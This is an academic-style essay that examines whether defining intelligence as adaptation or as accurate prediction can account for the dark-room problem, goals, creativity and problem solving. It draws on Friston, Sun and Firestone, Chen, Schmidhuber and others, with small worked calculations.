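Weighting predictions by their usefulness settles which ones should count most, but some critics of the prediction definition point out that a system could get them all right and still do nothing. An animal that knows exactly where food is still has to go and get it. Other critics argue that a system that aimed only to reduce its errors would hide from the world.

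### The dark room

Suppose a woman sits in a dark, silent room where nothing changes. She expects darkness and silence, and she is always right. Someone walking through a market makes small errors all the time, as traders shout and cyclists swerve. If intelligence is low prediction error, the woman in the room seems the more intelligent of the two. And if the brain's only job is to reduce error, it is hard to see why people don't look for such a room and stay there until they starve.

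Thornton and colleagues debated this objection, the dark-room problem, in the 2012 dialogue that also contains the camera robots. Thornton presented it as a dilemma. If we measure surprise by how often each sensation occurs, the best way to reduce surprise is to shut out sensation, and animals don't do that. If we measure it by the agent's own model, and that model can be anything, the problem goes away, but any behaviour can then count as reducing surprise, as with the robots.

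Friston replied that organisms minimise H(s | m), the average surprise of their sensations s given a model m, rather than H(s), the average surprise of the sensations taken by themselves. Suppose a street presents twenty scenes equally often. Taken by themselves, the scenes have an average surprise of ln 20, or about 3.0, while the unchanging room has a surprise of 0. But if a person's model gives each street scene a probability of 0.04 and total darkness 0.001, the street's average surprise is about 3.2 and the room's is about 6.9, so she should leave the room. Friston compared being in the room to arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty. There is little to see, but you are surprised until you find an explanation, such as that you have come a day early.

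He added that some animals do live in caves, and that evolution has given them models that predict darkness. Clark agreed that this explains why the room doesn't attract creatures like us, but he thought we would then have to explain how we became such creatures. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, quotes a recent version of the objection by Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that the point of perception and action is not just to reduce surprise. The reviewer gives much the same answer as Friston.

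*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark-room problem into three. The "negative problem" is why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't avoid all stimulation, and Friston's distinction largely solves it. The "positive problem" is why such an agent would play, explore or seize an unexpected opportunity. Gershman and Daw, quoted in the article, ask whether a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unusual for her. The "triviality problem" is the suspicion that theorists can explain anything by adding expectations to the model, which also arises in the debate over whether the free-energy principle has any content.

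The article suggests that the poor woman takes the ticket because of a deeper expectation, such as having enough to eat, which the money would help to fulfil. But if her brain learned its expectations from experience, decades of hunger should have taught her to expect hunger. The article therefore proposes that evolution builds some expectations into the body, for example into its metabolism, where a lifetime of experience can't change them.

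### Hungry but not surprised

*The Dark Room Problem*, a 2020 paper by the Johns Hopkins psychologists Sun and Firestone, renewed the objection. Many people first answer that hunger would soon drive anyone out of the room, but Sun and Firestone reply that hunger there is "highly predictable". They quote Klein, who observed that he could lie with his eyes shut and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. His predictions would be accurate, so minimising prediction error would give him no reason to get up.

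They find Friston's reply ingenious but dangerous because it relies on predictions that agents make about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". They compare it with an argument by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, roughly the rewards that follow it. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky objected that this could explain any behaviour. Predictions about oneself could be used in the same way, for example to say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

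Sun and Firestone also ask why an agent would act when it could revise its prediction instead. Suppose a thirsty man predicts that he is drinking. He can remove the error by finding water, or by predicting that he will stay thirsty, which takes less effort. A theorist might say that the man can't revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty". But hunger strikers and people keeping a religious fast seem to revise predictions of this kind. If the theorist adds an exception for each such case, the prediction only describes what people do and no longer explains it.

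Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that predictions have to be optimistic if they are to lead to action. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, which makes the animal search for food. As with the cold dog, precision determines whether an agent acts or revises its expectation. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily one. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics and finds that she isn't may lower her expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief. As evidence that confident expectations affect the body, the paper cites placebo studies in which the amount of pain relief varied with how confidently people expected it.

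They also argue that ordinary psychology does no better. We learn very little from being told that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. This is a fair reply to the charge of triviality, but it shows only that both explanations can be empty. A theory that promises to replace desires should explain more than desires do.

### Expected free energy

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave a more mathematical reply. Free energy, a computable quantity that is never smaller than surprise, applies to observations the agent has already made. Expected free energy applies to the observations the agent predicts under each plan it could follow, and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest total expected free energy.

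One part of this total is the risk, which measures how far a plan's likely outcomes are from the outcomes that the agent is built to expect. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, use it to rank plans. If q(o) is the probability of an outcome o under a plan, and p(o) is the built-in probability of that outcome, then

risk = Σ q(o) ln [q(o) / p(o)]

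Suppose an agent is built to expect to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. If it stays in the dark room, it will certainly be hungry, but if it forages, it will be fed 70 percent of the time.

Risk of staying = 1 × ln (1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30

Risk of foraging = 0.7 × ln (0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln (0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15

The agent therefore forages. Ambiguity, the other part of expected free energy, measures how much doubt the agent's observations would leave about the state of the world. It is zero here because the agent can always tell whether it is hungry.

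Schwartenbeck and colleagues show that a plan's risk is the average surprise of its outcomes, given the built-in expectation, minus their entropy, or uncertainty. For foraging, this is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15. Because entropy lowers risk, an agent that likes several outcomes about equally will vary its choices. Someone who likes two chocolate bars equally has a risk of 0.69 if she always buys the same one and 0 if she buys each half the time. They suggest that this may be why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars, where one option is usually clearly better.

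Under this formula, however, a plan certain to feed the foraging agent would have a risk of ln (1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, while a plan that fed it nine times in ten would have a risk of 0. The agent would turn down a certain meal for a likely one, which no hungry animal should do. A defender can avoid this by raising the built-in probability of being fed to 0.999, which lowers the risk of the certain meal to 0.001, but then the defender has chosen the number to fit what the animal wants.

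### Curiosity and the comfortable room

Seth and colleagues emphasise another way of dividing expected free energy. The instrumental part favours outcomes that the agent is built to expect, and the epistemic part favours plans that would teach it something. An agent may therefore accept more error now to predict better later. On their account, this gives it a reason to leave the dark room even if it isn't hungry.

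In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies exactly the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal. The agent in the example would stay there, since a room certain to feed it would have a risk of 0.11 and foraging would still have a risk of 0.15. Sun and Firestone doubt that a person would stay.

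Curiosity can change the result. Suppose going out would also show the agent whether a nearby valley has water, and that the agent thinks both answers are equally likely and prefers neither. The information is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, so the total for going out falls to 0.15 − 0.69 = −0.54, and the agent leaves. Once it knows the answer, that advantage disappears and it goes back to the room.

People don't behave like this. Sun and Firestone point out that we replay favourite songs that have nothing left to teach us, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip, although she will have little time to use what she learns. They also complain that Seth and colleagues never specify the period over which an agent minimises its error. A theorist who can choose the period afterwards can explain either a decision to stay in the room or a decision to leave it. If leaving added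 30 units of error this week and saved one unit a day afterwards, an agent that planned a month ahead would stay and one that planned a year ahead would leave.

Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. They cite models based on the free-energy principle that predict where people will move their eyes to gain information. These successes support the models as accounts of eye movements, but they are not evidence that people climb mountains or have children to reduce prediction errors.

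### A goal under the name of a prediction

The foraging agent leaves the room because it has a built-in expectation of food. If we change that expectation from 0.9 to 0.1 and leave everything else the same, staying has a risk of 0.11 and foraging a risk of 1.03, so the agent stays and starves. It forecasts just as well as before, since it still predicts that staying leads to hunger and that foraging succeeds 70 percent of the time.

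The number that makes the difference is a "goal prior". Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that these priors are fixed and don't depend on sensory input, and they describe the outcomes as desired. Evidence can't change such an expectation, and the agent acts to fulfil it, so most people would call it a goal rather than a forecast.

Anyone who defines intelligence as accurate prediction must therefore decide whether to score such expectations. Suppose a famine cuts the agent's success at finding food to one day in ten. If we score its built-in expectation of 0.9 as a forecast, that expectation gets about 0.37 on Gamez's accuracy scale. An agent that expected food one day in ten would get a perfect 1, so an animal could become more intelligent by coming to expect hunger. If we don't score such expectations, we avoid this absurd result, but the definition then leaves out the agent's goals.

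Some theorists who work with the free-energy principle make a similar point. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, imagines standing under a shower that is too hot. The best explanation for the sensations is that the water is scalding, and any experiment will confirm it. A system designed only to find the truth would accept this conclusion and get burnt. To get out, it has to treat being scalded as extremely unlikely even while it is happening. Bruineberg therefore compares the brain to a "crooked scientist", who manipulates the world to protect the theory "I am alive". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the same distinction in technical terms. An agent that minimises free energy only comes to know its environment unless it has preferences, which also lead it to act in ways that suit it.

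Sun and Firestone object that the optimism reply relies on "smuggling in desires". An optimistic prediction is a prediction of what you want, so we have to know what someone wants before we can say which of their predictions are optimistic. One person might optimistically predict a feast, and an ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) criticises the word "optimism" from within the free-energy camp. An agent whose natural home was a dark room would "optimistically" expect to sit in the dark, but the article denies that seeking out uninteresting states is optimistic.

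Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty. Suppose a man going out for the evening predicts that he will drink too much, so he takes little cash and asks his friends to watch him. If people act to make their predictions come true, his prediction should make him drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues could answer that this prediction lacks the kind of precision that leads to action. But precision is supposed to measure how reliable a prediction is, and he may be very sure, from long experience, that he will drink too much. If "precision" here means whatever makes someone pursue an outcome, it is just another word for wanting that outcome.

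The brain may still use one kind of signal for both forecasts and goals. Van de Cruys and colleagues see no essential difference between them, and the child who lowers her opinion of her mathematical talent is a good example of one turning into the other. However, we judge a forecast by whether it fits the world, and a goal partly by whether the agent has good reason to pursue it, which accuracy does not measure.

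A defender of the prediction definition can accept this, because a definition of intelligence doesn't have to explain motivation. The brain may have other sources of motivation, as in the "mixed" theories that *The Problems with Prediction* describes, where some processes pursue rewards without modelling their causes. The article warns that these theories give up much of predictive processing's appeal as a single account of the mind, but that is a problem for the theory of the brain, not for the definition. By this definition, the woman in the dark room is no more intelligent than she was outside, because her surroundings have become easier to predict but her ability to predict hasn't changed. Her predictions there also count for little on Gamez's measure, since a thousand predictions of darkness compress to almost nothing.

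### Errors take time to correct

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, complains that the theory's toolkit has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", and he is equally concerned about speed. An animal facing an approaching lion needs an answer at once, but a system that improves its guesses by correcting errors may need many rounds to reach one.

The number of rounds depends on how much information each error signal carries. Klein's example is a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another and hears only "no". If there are eight possible foods, the parent will need 4.5 guesses on average, whereas the toddler could just name the food. The toddler's answer would contain three bits of information, and each "no" contains at most one. At the other extreme, if you open your front door and find an elephant, an error signal detailed enough to correct your expectation would be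 detailed enough to describe the elephant by itself, so the brain would gain nothing by sending a prediction as well.

Both sides of this debate cite a 1970 article by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby. Friston cites its theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Klein cites its claim that regulation by error is primitive, and its suggestion that control in advance evolved to overcome this weakness. The two points are compatible, because an animal needs some kind of model to act in advance. A gazelle that runs before the lion charges is acting on a prediction, without waiting for an error to correct. Klein's criticism therefore applies more to theories in which the brain passes on only errors than to the idea that intelligence is accurate prediction. It does show that accuracy isn't enough for control, since an accurate prediction can come too late.

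Klein accepts that correcting errors works well for some tasks, such as controlling movement, where the brain can use a copy of its command to the muscles to predict the result before sensory feedback arrives.

### The idle forecaster

Chen argues that predictive ability can explain how a student knows that she will be late for school, but not why she starts to run. Two people can foresee the same rain, yet only one may take an umbrella, and a weather model forecasts well without acting at all. This objection does not depend on the dark room problem.

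Chen's solution, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction, so taking an umbrella by mistake and staying dry does not count. In another of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, although both made the same forecast.

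Chen also divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger. A person uses what she knows to work through possible actions and their consequences, and revises the probabilities as she learns more. A fan may think a baseball team is very unlikely to score 20 runs, but much more likely to do so if it has 19 after eight innings. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as jumping out of the way of a truck or catching a pen as it rolls off a table. Chen thinks it relies on recognising patterns and leaves no time for revision. Chen suggests that fungi and plants probably lack spontaneous prediction, so the division helps keep the definition from covering too much.

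The division between reactive and spontaneous prediction depends on both what starts a prediction and how much thought goes into it, and these don't always go together. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes about her opponent's move is responding to an outside event, but she considers many possibilities and revises her estimates of them. Chen regards the predictions of current AI systems as mainly reactive, which is part of why Chen judges that these systems can't count as intelligent. But an AI agent that plans a long programming task, runs its code and changes the plan when the code fails does much of what Chen describes as spontaneous prediction, even if a person set the task.

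The umbrella example also probably doesn't show a difference in intelligence. Suppose both people put the chance of rain at 0.7 and would lose 10 units of comfort by getting wet. The first would lose 2 units by carrying an umbrella and an average of 7 by going without, so she takes one. The second has a bad shoulder and would lose 8 by carrying one, so he leaves it at home. Both have used the forecast well. If the second person had no bad shoulder and just couldn't be bothered, many people would sooner call him lazy than unintelligent.

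Suppose engineers connect the weather model to a greenhouse so that the vents close whenever it forecasts rain. The model now affects the world, and the plants benefit, but it would be strange to say that adding a motor made it more intelligent. Conversely, a paralysed woman who can't communicate may understand her situation perfectly and be unable to do anything about it, but she is still intelligent. The weather model's narrowness is a better reason to deny that it is intelligent than its inability to act. It can forecast rain but can't predict what a child will do with a puddle, and the woman can predict both.

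### Does "benefit" bring fitness back?

Chen calls the capacity to get good results from one's predictions "gainability" and divides it into two abilities. The first is thinking of available actions, which Chen connects with creativity. The second is judging how good a situation is for oneself. Without the second, Chen says, a system couldn't tell whether it was doing better or worse than before, and we might call viruses and plants intelligent.

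The account then depends on what makes a situation good. Chen sometimes appeals to biology, arguing that creatures that gain no benefit have no survival advantage. But if benefit means survival and reproduction, the earlier counterexamples apply again. The couple who plan carefully for a life without children make accurate predictions and use them well, but they gain no fitness.

Elsewhere Chen measures benefit by what the individual values. Someone who works hard for her family, or harms herself for her religion or country, can act intelligently if she cares about these things more than about herself. This covers both the childless couple and the engineer who drowns to save her crew. Chen reports that Tjøstheim and Stephens left benefit out of their account largely because it depends on the observer's opinion. For example, whether an animal that licks its wound seems intelligent depends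 on whether the observer thinks licking helps wounds to heal or causes infection. Chen accepts some subjectivity as part of the ordinary concept of intelligence. But whether licking helps wounds to heal is a question of fact that a vet could investigate, and the subjective part is what the animal cares about.

Benefits also depend on a person's means. Someone who foresaw the olive harvest and thought of the presses, but had no money to reserve them, would gain nothing. Gamez's weaker agent, which works out how to move the rock but can't lift it, is in the same position. Chen could avoid this problem by asking how good a person's choice was, given their aims, their predictions and the actions open to them. That would be a reasonable standard, and it refers to neither fitness nor wealth. But it only measures how well people pursue their aims, and gives no reason to have one aim rather than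 another.

It would therefore not exclude the dark room. A woman who wants only quiet, and who correctly predicts that the room will provide it, benefits from her prediction as much as anyone could. Chen could reply that starving to death can't be a benefit, whatever the woman wants, but then survival would again be the standard.

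## Can these definitions account for creativity?

Even an agent with a good reason to leave the dark room could spend its life repeating itself. People also write symphonies, propose theories and make tools that nobody asked for, and most of us take this as a sign of intelligence. Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable, and neither definition easily explains newness.

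### Inventions that suit no present demand

If intelligence is adaptation, a creative act should help someone fit their surroundings, but many creative acts don't do so at the time. Greek geometers worked out the properties of the ellipse about eighteen centuries before Kepler used it to describe the orbits of the planets. If we judge their work by its usefulness, it became far more intelligent in the seventeenth century, even though the reasoning in it hadn't changed.

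Sternberg can reply that broad adaptation includes reshaping the environment, so an inventor may create the demand for an invention. This reply works for the telephone, which was useless until other people had one, but less well for a poem that its author burns. Sternberg also makes creative skill one of the four parts of adaptive intelligence, but including it doesn't show that it is a kind of adaptation.

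A better reply is that adaptive processes can be very inventive. In digital evolution, computer programs copy themselves with random changes, and the most successful copies survive. Lehman et al. report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that this process sometimes finds clever solutions that the researchers had thought impossible. But selection can only keep or discard what the random changes produce, and most of those changes aren't useful.

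### The candle problem

If intelligence is low prediction error, originality looks like a failure. Readers who could predict every sentence of a novel would make no errors, but they would find it dull. Creative work can also surprise its maker, as when a potter opens the kiln and finds a colour she didn't expect.

Tjøstheim and Stephens list creativity among the things their theory does not fully cover. They suggest that a nervous system needs some noise, or random activity, to reach all its possible states, and that this noise helps explain the odd associations people make when their minds wander. The noise is useful for prediction only if the brain suppresses it when it doesn't help.

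Their example is a puzzle by the German psychologist Karl Duncker. A person gets a candle, some tacks and a box of matches, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People tend to miss this because they see the box as a container, and Duncker found that they did better when he gave them empty boxes.

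In Tjøstheim and Stephens's explanation, the solver has to attend to the box's stiffness and ignore its volume. If she has four kinds of object with six properties each, there are 24 object-and-property pairs to consider, but only four if she thinks about stiffness alone. This makes the puzzle much easier, but someone who already knows that she needs something stiff has solved much of it.

Accurate prediction contributes little to solving the puzzle. If someone had asked the solver at the start whether a matchbox tacked to a wall would hold up a candle, she would probably have said yes, so her prediction about the box was as good before she had the idea as afterwards. A defender of the prediction definition could answer that she also believed nothing on the table would support the candle, and that solving the puzzle corrected this error. But she discovered that error only by having the idea.

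### Creativity as having more options

Chen also treats creativity as part of gainability, separate from prediction. Creative people think of more "afforded actions" (a notion from the psychologist James Gibson), which are actions that an agent sees as possible given its abilities and surroundings. A student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds one or two.

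Chen distinguishes creativity from prediction because someone can predict very accurately and still think of few things to do. Chen also argues that people should predict a chess game equally well whether they are playing it or watching it on television, so predictive ability does not include proposing actions. The chess argument is weak, because a spectator has to think of the moves a player might make to be able to predict the game.

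Chen thinks we would consider someone with many ideas highly intelligent even if her predictions were poor. If each idea has a one in ten chance of being good, someone with ten ideas has about a 65 percent chance of having at least one good one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if she can't tell which idea is good and has time to try only one, her chance of success is still 10 percent. Having more options helps her only if she can predict, at least roughly, how they will turn out.

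Chen's definition therefore allows for creativity by adding another ability to prediction, which Chen admits makes the definition less simple. It also doesn't explain how people come up with their options. In Chen's terms, the person who solves the candle problem has one more afforded action than the person who doesn't, but this describes the difference between them without explaining it.

### Interest as compression progress

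The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), tried to explain creativity without adding a separate ability. He starts from the idea that prediction and compression are closely related. Anyone who can predict most of a long sequence can store it in less space by recording the prediction rule and the places where it fails. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, but it greatly shortens a record of how apples fall.

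Schmidhuber proposes that an agent should get an internal reward whenever it learns to compress its past observations better. The reward is the number of bits (binary digits) it needed before learning minus the number it needs afterwards, for the same data. Suppose an agent can watch three things:

| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern it can learn | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
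| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern it already knows | 200 | 200 | 0 |

An agent that sought low prediction error would keep watching a familiar pattern, while one that sought high error would end up watching noise, which never becomes predictable. Schmidhuber's 1990 system rewarded error, but by 1991 he had recognised this flaw and begun to reward improvement in prediction instead. On his account, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because neither lets the agent improve its predictions.

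The reward also runs out. If the agent later compresses the pattern from 600 bits to 520 and then to 500, it earns 80 and then 20, and it should soon look for something else. Schmidhuber thinks a lack of such progress is why we don't want to hear a song for the eleventh time in a row, or one so strange that we can't find any order in it.

According to Schmidhuber, artists and scientists seek this reward by making or discovering new patterns. An artist may combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts do separately. For example, a listener who needs 300 bits to describe each of two melodies might need only 310 bits for both, a saving of 290, after noticing that one is the other played backwards. Scientists do the same but state the new regularity formally, while an artist or listener may feel the progress without being able to say what it was.

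This account removes much of the conflict between creativity and low prediction error. A creative work is surprising at first but then helps people reduce their errors, which fits the definition if intelligence is the ability to lower error. There is some evidence that people prefer what they can learn. Kidd and her colleagues found that infants of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from events that were very easy or very hard to predict. But the infants only watched and didn't make anything, and a preference for moderate difficulty is not quite the same as a preference for fast learning. Schmidhuber suggested a more direct test, in which people would learn sequences and rate how rewarding this was, to see whether the ratings were highest when their predictions improved fastest.

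Schmidhuber's account does more to explain why someone would want to make new things than how they make them. He found the simple geometry behind two of his own drawings after "hundreds of frustrating failed attempts". The promise of progress may explain why he kept trying and how he knew he had succeeded, but not where the attempts came from. He acknowledges that his framework specifies a creative system's objectives but not how to achieve them.

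### Why predictors go looking for surprises

Clark, who took part in the dark-room debate with Friston, doubts that any rule of this kind is enough. In *A nice surprise?*, Clark (2017) imagines a room that contains only a monitor with an endless supply of simple puzzles, each allowing steady improvement until the next appears. An agent that wanted only to keep reducing its errors could stay there for ever, though few of us would say it was flourishing. Clark argues that the same objection applies to any goal defined purely in terms of information, since someone can always design a trivial environment that satisfies it.

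In Clark's view, people mostly escape such traps because they live in "designer worlds" of art, science, sport and fashion that they keep rebuilding. A pianist learns to predict complex melodies and the movements that produce them, but then other musicians write pieces that she can't yet predict. As her culture changes, her brain has new errors to reduce. In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) ask how creatures that minimise uncertainty can be creative. They call this the "enlightened room problem", and they too look for the solution mainly in the environment.

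Clark adds that new ideas often depend on changes that seem to have little to do with them. He cites case studies by the philosopher Michael Wheeler in which new equipment and the acoustics of a room led to new forms of music. A musician in a cathedral, for instance, might write slower music because fast notes blur together there. Her music would be original even though she was adapting to the building.

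This explains why a person who grows up among painters and mathematicians will keep meeting new things. It explains less well how the painters and mathematicians make the things that surprise everyone else. Clark can answer that each change to the culture prompts further changes, so a few accidents might start the process. But he also says that our social and intellectual histories mostly explain the modern mind, and that these histories are full of chance. If so, prediction alone does not explain much of human creativity.

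### Finding the goal by ignoring it

An obvious measure of success can also hinder invention. Someone with a finger stuck in each end of a woven finger trap wants to pull them apart, but pulling tightens the trap, so she has to push her fingers together first.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) use this example in *Abandoning Objectives* to introduce novelty search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program bred new networks from those whose robots finished nearest the goal. Novelty search ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere unusual. It scored each robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual at the time. A robot in a crowded dead end beside the goal therefore scored close to zero.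 A third version chose parents at random.

Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on a hard maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs, the goal-seeking version in 3, and random choice in 4. The maze had dead ends that led close to the goal, so robots that got closer to it often got stuck. On an easier maze, novelty search and the goal-seeking version always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average and the goal-seeking version 56,334.

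Novelty search does not always work. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the goal-seeking version in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without getting any better at navigating mazes. The researchers also had to choose to measure novelty by where a robot finished, and to check whether each robot had reached the goal.

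The results are a problem for the view that creative success comes from fitting the environment a little better at each step, because the goal-seeking robots were selected to do roughly that. An adaptation theorist can still say that the winning robot was the best adapted in the end. Prediction theorists have to explain how novelty search, which had no model of the maze and made no forecasts, produced solutions that the other methods rarely found.

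### Does prediction produce ideas or choose between them?

Psychologists have long suspected that creative thought resembles evolution, with one stage that produces variations and another that keeps the good ones. According to *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought*, researchers now broadly agree that people don't produce variations completely blindly, because what has worked before partly guides what they try next.

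Prediction could provide this guidance. Suppose 5 of a chemist's 1,000 compounds would kill a certain bacterium. If she tests them in random order, she will need about 167 tests on average to find one. If her knowledge of chemistry lets her pick out 100 compounds that include 4 of the 5, she will need about 20. She has used prediction to decide what to try, as well as to judge the results. But she will never test the fifth compound, which may be the most original discovery because her theory ruled it out.

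*Mind the gap*, an article on computational and neuroscientific approaches to creativity, gives prediction a larger role. It proposes that the brain never stops generating predictions, and that its predictive mechanisms "freewheel" when the senses supply little input. The predictions are then less tied to the situation, and some reach consciousness because nothing more urgent is competing with them. If this is right, the ideas people have on a quiet walk are predictions made with little sensory input to correct them.

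A computer simulation shows how a predictive model could produce new things. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), each agent takes an artefact from its memory and gradually alters it to lower its expected free energy. Roughly, this quantity is

λ × (how improbable the artefact is on the agent's own model) − (how far it departs from what the agent's society expects)

where λ is a weight that the researchers set. Suppose an agent could make a dull artefact with an improbability of 0.5 and a departure of 0.1, a fresh one with 0.9 and 1.2, or a bizarre one with 3.0 and 2.0. If λ is 1, the three score 0.4, −0.3 and 1.0, so the agent makes the fresh one. If λ is 0.3, they score 0.05, −0.93 and −1.1, and it makes the bizarre one. The agent's model is the same in both cases, so its predictions are equally accurate, but it is more adventurous in the second.

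People may differ in the same way. Two poets might know equally well how likely each word is to follow "the cat sat on the", but one always writes the most likely word, while the other sometimes chooses an unlikely one and keeps it if the line works. Only the second will write anything new, yet they would score the same on a measure of predictive accuracy. Prediction explains how people choose between ideas, and it may supply much of the material for new ones, but it doesn't explain why some people are more original than others with the same knowledge. A definition meant to include creativity therefore has to add something, as Chen's does.

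Nobody yet knows how much of that originality comes from having more ideas and how much from choosing well among them. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* criticizes the standard tests of creativity for not measuring the two separately. A test that scores only the final answer gives the same mark to someone who thought of it immediately and someone who first rejected fifty others.

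## Can these definitions account for problem solving?

The person who tacks the matchbox to the wall has a new idea, but she also solves a problem. Many researchers see problem solving as the core of intelligence. Chen cites a meta-analysis in which tests of complex problem solving correlated at 0.43 with IQ scores. A test of this kind may ask people to reach a sales target in a simulated shop. Anyone who defines intelligence as adaptation or accurate prediction has to explain what a problem is and how the favoured ability helps to solve it.

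### A problem as an obstacle

Tjøstheim and Stephens count an obstacle between an animal and its food, mate or safety as a problem when getting past it takes more mental than physical effort. For example, a crow has a problem when it has to work out how an experimenter's mechanism releases food. Whether something is an obstacle also depends on the animal. A fallen tree hardly delays a healthy antelope but may stop one with an injured foot.

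Both definitions can account for problem solving. An animal that solves a problem gets something it needs, and an animal that predicts accurately can reject bad solutions without using energy to try them.

Portia, a spider that plans detours to its prey with little sign of learning, is a good test of these definitions. It hesitates when it finds more or fewer lures than it would expect. Scientists usually interpret such hesitation in animals with larger brains as a sign of a failed expectation, so the spider seems to make predictions too.

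Tjøstheim and Stephens call the jumping spider Portia narrowly intelligent. They suggest that its small range and stable surroundings put little pressure on its ancestors to apply what they learned in one place to another. Chen, however, thinks people usually consider small jumping spiders to have little or no intelligence.

Tjøstheim and Stephens have the better case. Chen is reporting a common opinion, and most people who hold it have probably never heard of the detour experiment. The spider in Chen's example, which uses different movements for different prey, could be following fixed habits, but such habits less easily explain how a spider chooses an unfamiliar path to a hidden target. However, the experiment poses a problem for Colvin's view that intelligence is the capacity to learn, because Portia may solve a problem at its first attempt and still learn little from failing at the next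 one.

### Problems with no bearing on survival

Chen asks how an ability to adapt to the environment would help a chess player choose her next move. She has no obstacle between herself and food, and although she may want a prize or her friends' respect, that doesn't explain why one move is better than another. A defender can reasonably reply that the game is itself an environment, with its own rules and dangers, and that a good player adapts to it. But "adapting to the game" then just means playing well enough to win. The definition equates intelligence with success at whatever problem someone faces, and loses its link to biology.

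In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) suggests a way to restore the link. When people work towards a goal, they also experiment, which may help them reach other goals later. He thinks this could explain why people spend time on games, leisure and art, which don't directly affect their fitness. But even if this is true, it doesn't explain why some people play chess well, only why people play it at all. The same is true of pure mathematics, where a proof is equally sound whether or not anyone uses it.

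Hochberg also distinguishes solving, which deals with the next step, from planning, which divides a goal into a sequence of smaller ones. Chess illustrates Chen's complaint that the adaptation definition undervalues planning. A player who gives up her queen to force checkmate three moves later has adapted badly if she is judged by her position just after the sacrifice.

A defender can judge the player by the result of the game, but Chen objects to this too. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have more marshmallows if they waited. If we score each moment separately, the child who eats at once scores higher. If we score only the final result, we can't distinguish a child who waited because she foresaw the reward from one who just wasn't hungry.

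The prediction definition accounts for these cases better, because an experimenter can ask the children beforehand what they expect to happen, and the chess player can explain which replies she foresaw. But the definition still leaves out part of what we admire in her, since another player might foresee the same checkmate and lack the nerve to give up the queen.

### How could natural selection prepare anyone for the new?

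People can play chess, although our distant ancestors never did. In 2002, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked how natural selection, which builds complex abilities in response to conditions that recur over many generations, could have built an ability to solve problems that have never occurred before.

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argues that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. He gives the example of lightning setting fire to a tree near a camp, where people then have to stop the fire or escape. Each such problem was different, he argues, but together they may have been frequent enough for selection to favour a general ability to deal with them.

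Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that a problem can't be both frequent and non-recurring. But different emergencies can be frequent as a group even if each kind is rare. If 500 kinds of emergency each arose once in 1,000 generations, one would arise every two generations on average. Still, Koenigshofer is right that selection could favour a single ability only if the emergencies had something in common.

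Koenigshofer thinks these emergencies had a few abstract relations in common, namely cause and effect, similarity, and covariation, which is the tendency of some events to occur together. The fire near the camp resembles earlier fires, lightning and fire tend to occur together, and water or dirt puts fires out. Over many generations, the details of emergencies vary too much for selection to act on them, but the relations stay the same, so selection can build an innate grasp of them into the mind. He adds that if a change of place made an event new, an apple falling in Yorkshire and another falling in London would have nothing in common, and Newton would have had no law to discover.

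This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it doesn't fully explain how people solve new problems. Almost any two things are similar in some respect. A burning tree has the colour of a sunset and the danger of a flood, and the people in the camp have to know which similarity matters. Cosmides and Tooby suggested that general intelligence emerges when many specialised abilities, such as those for choosing mates and detecting cheats, work together. If so, these abilities could provide some of the knowledge of which similarities matter.

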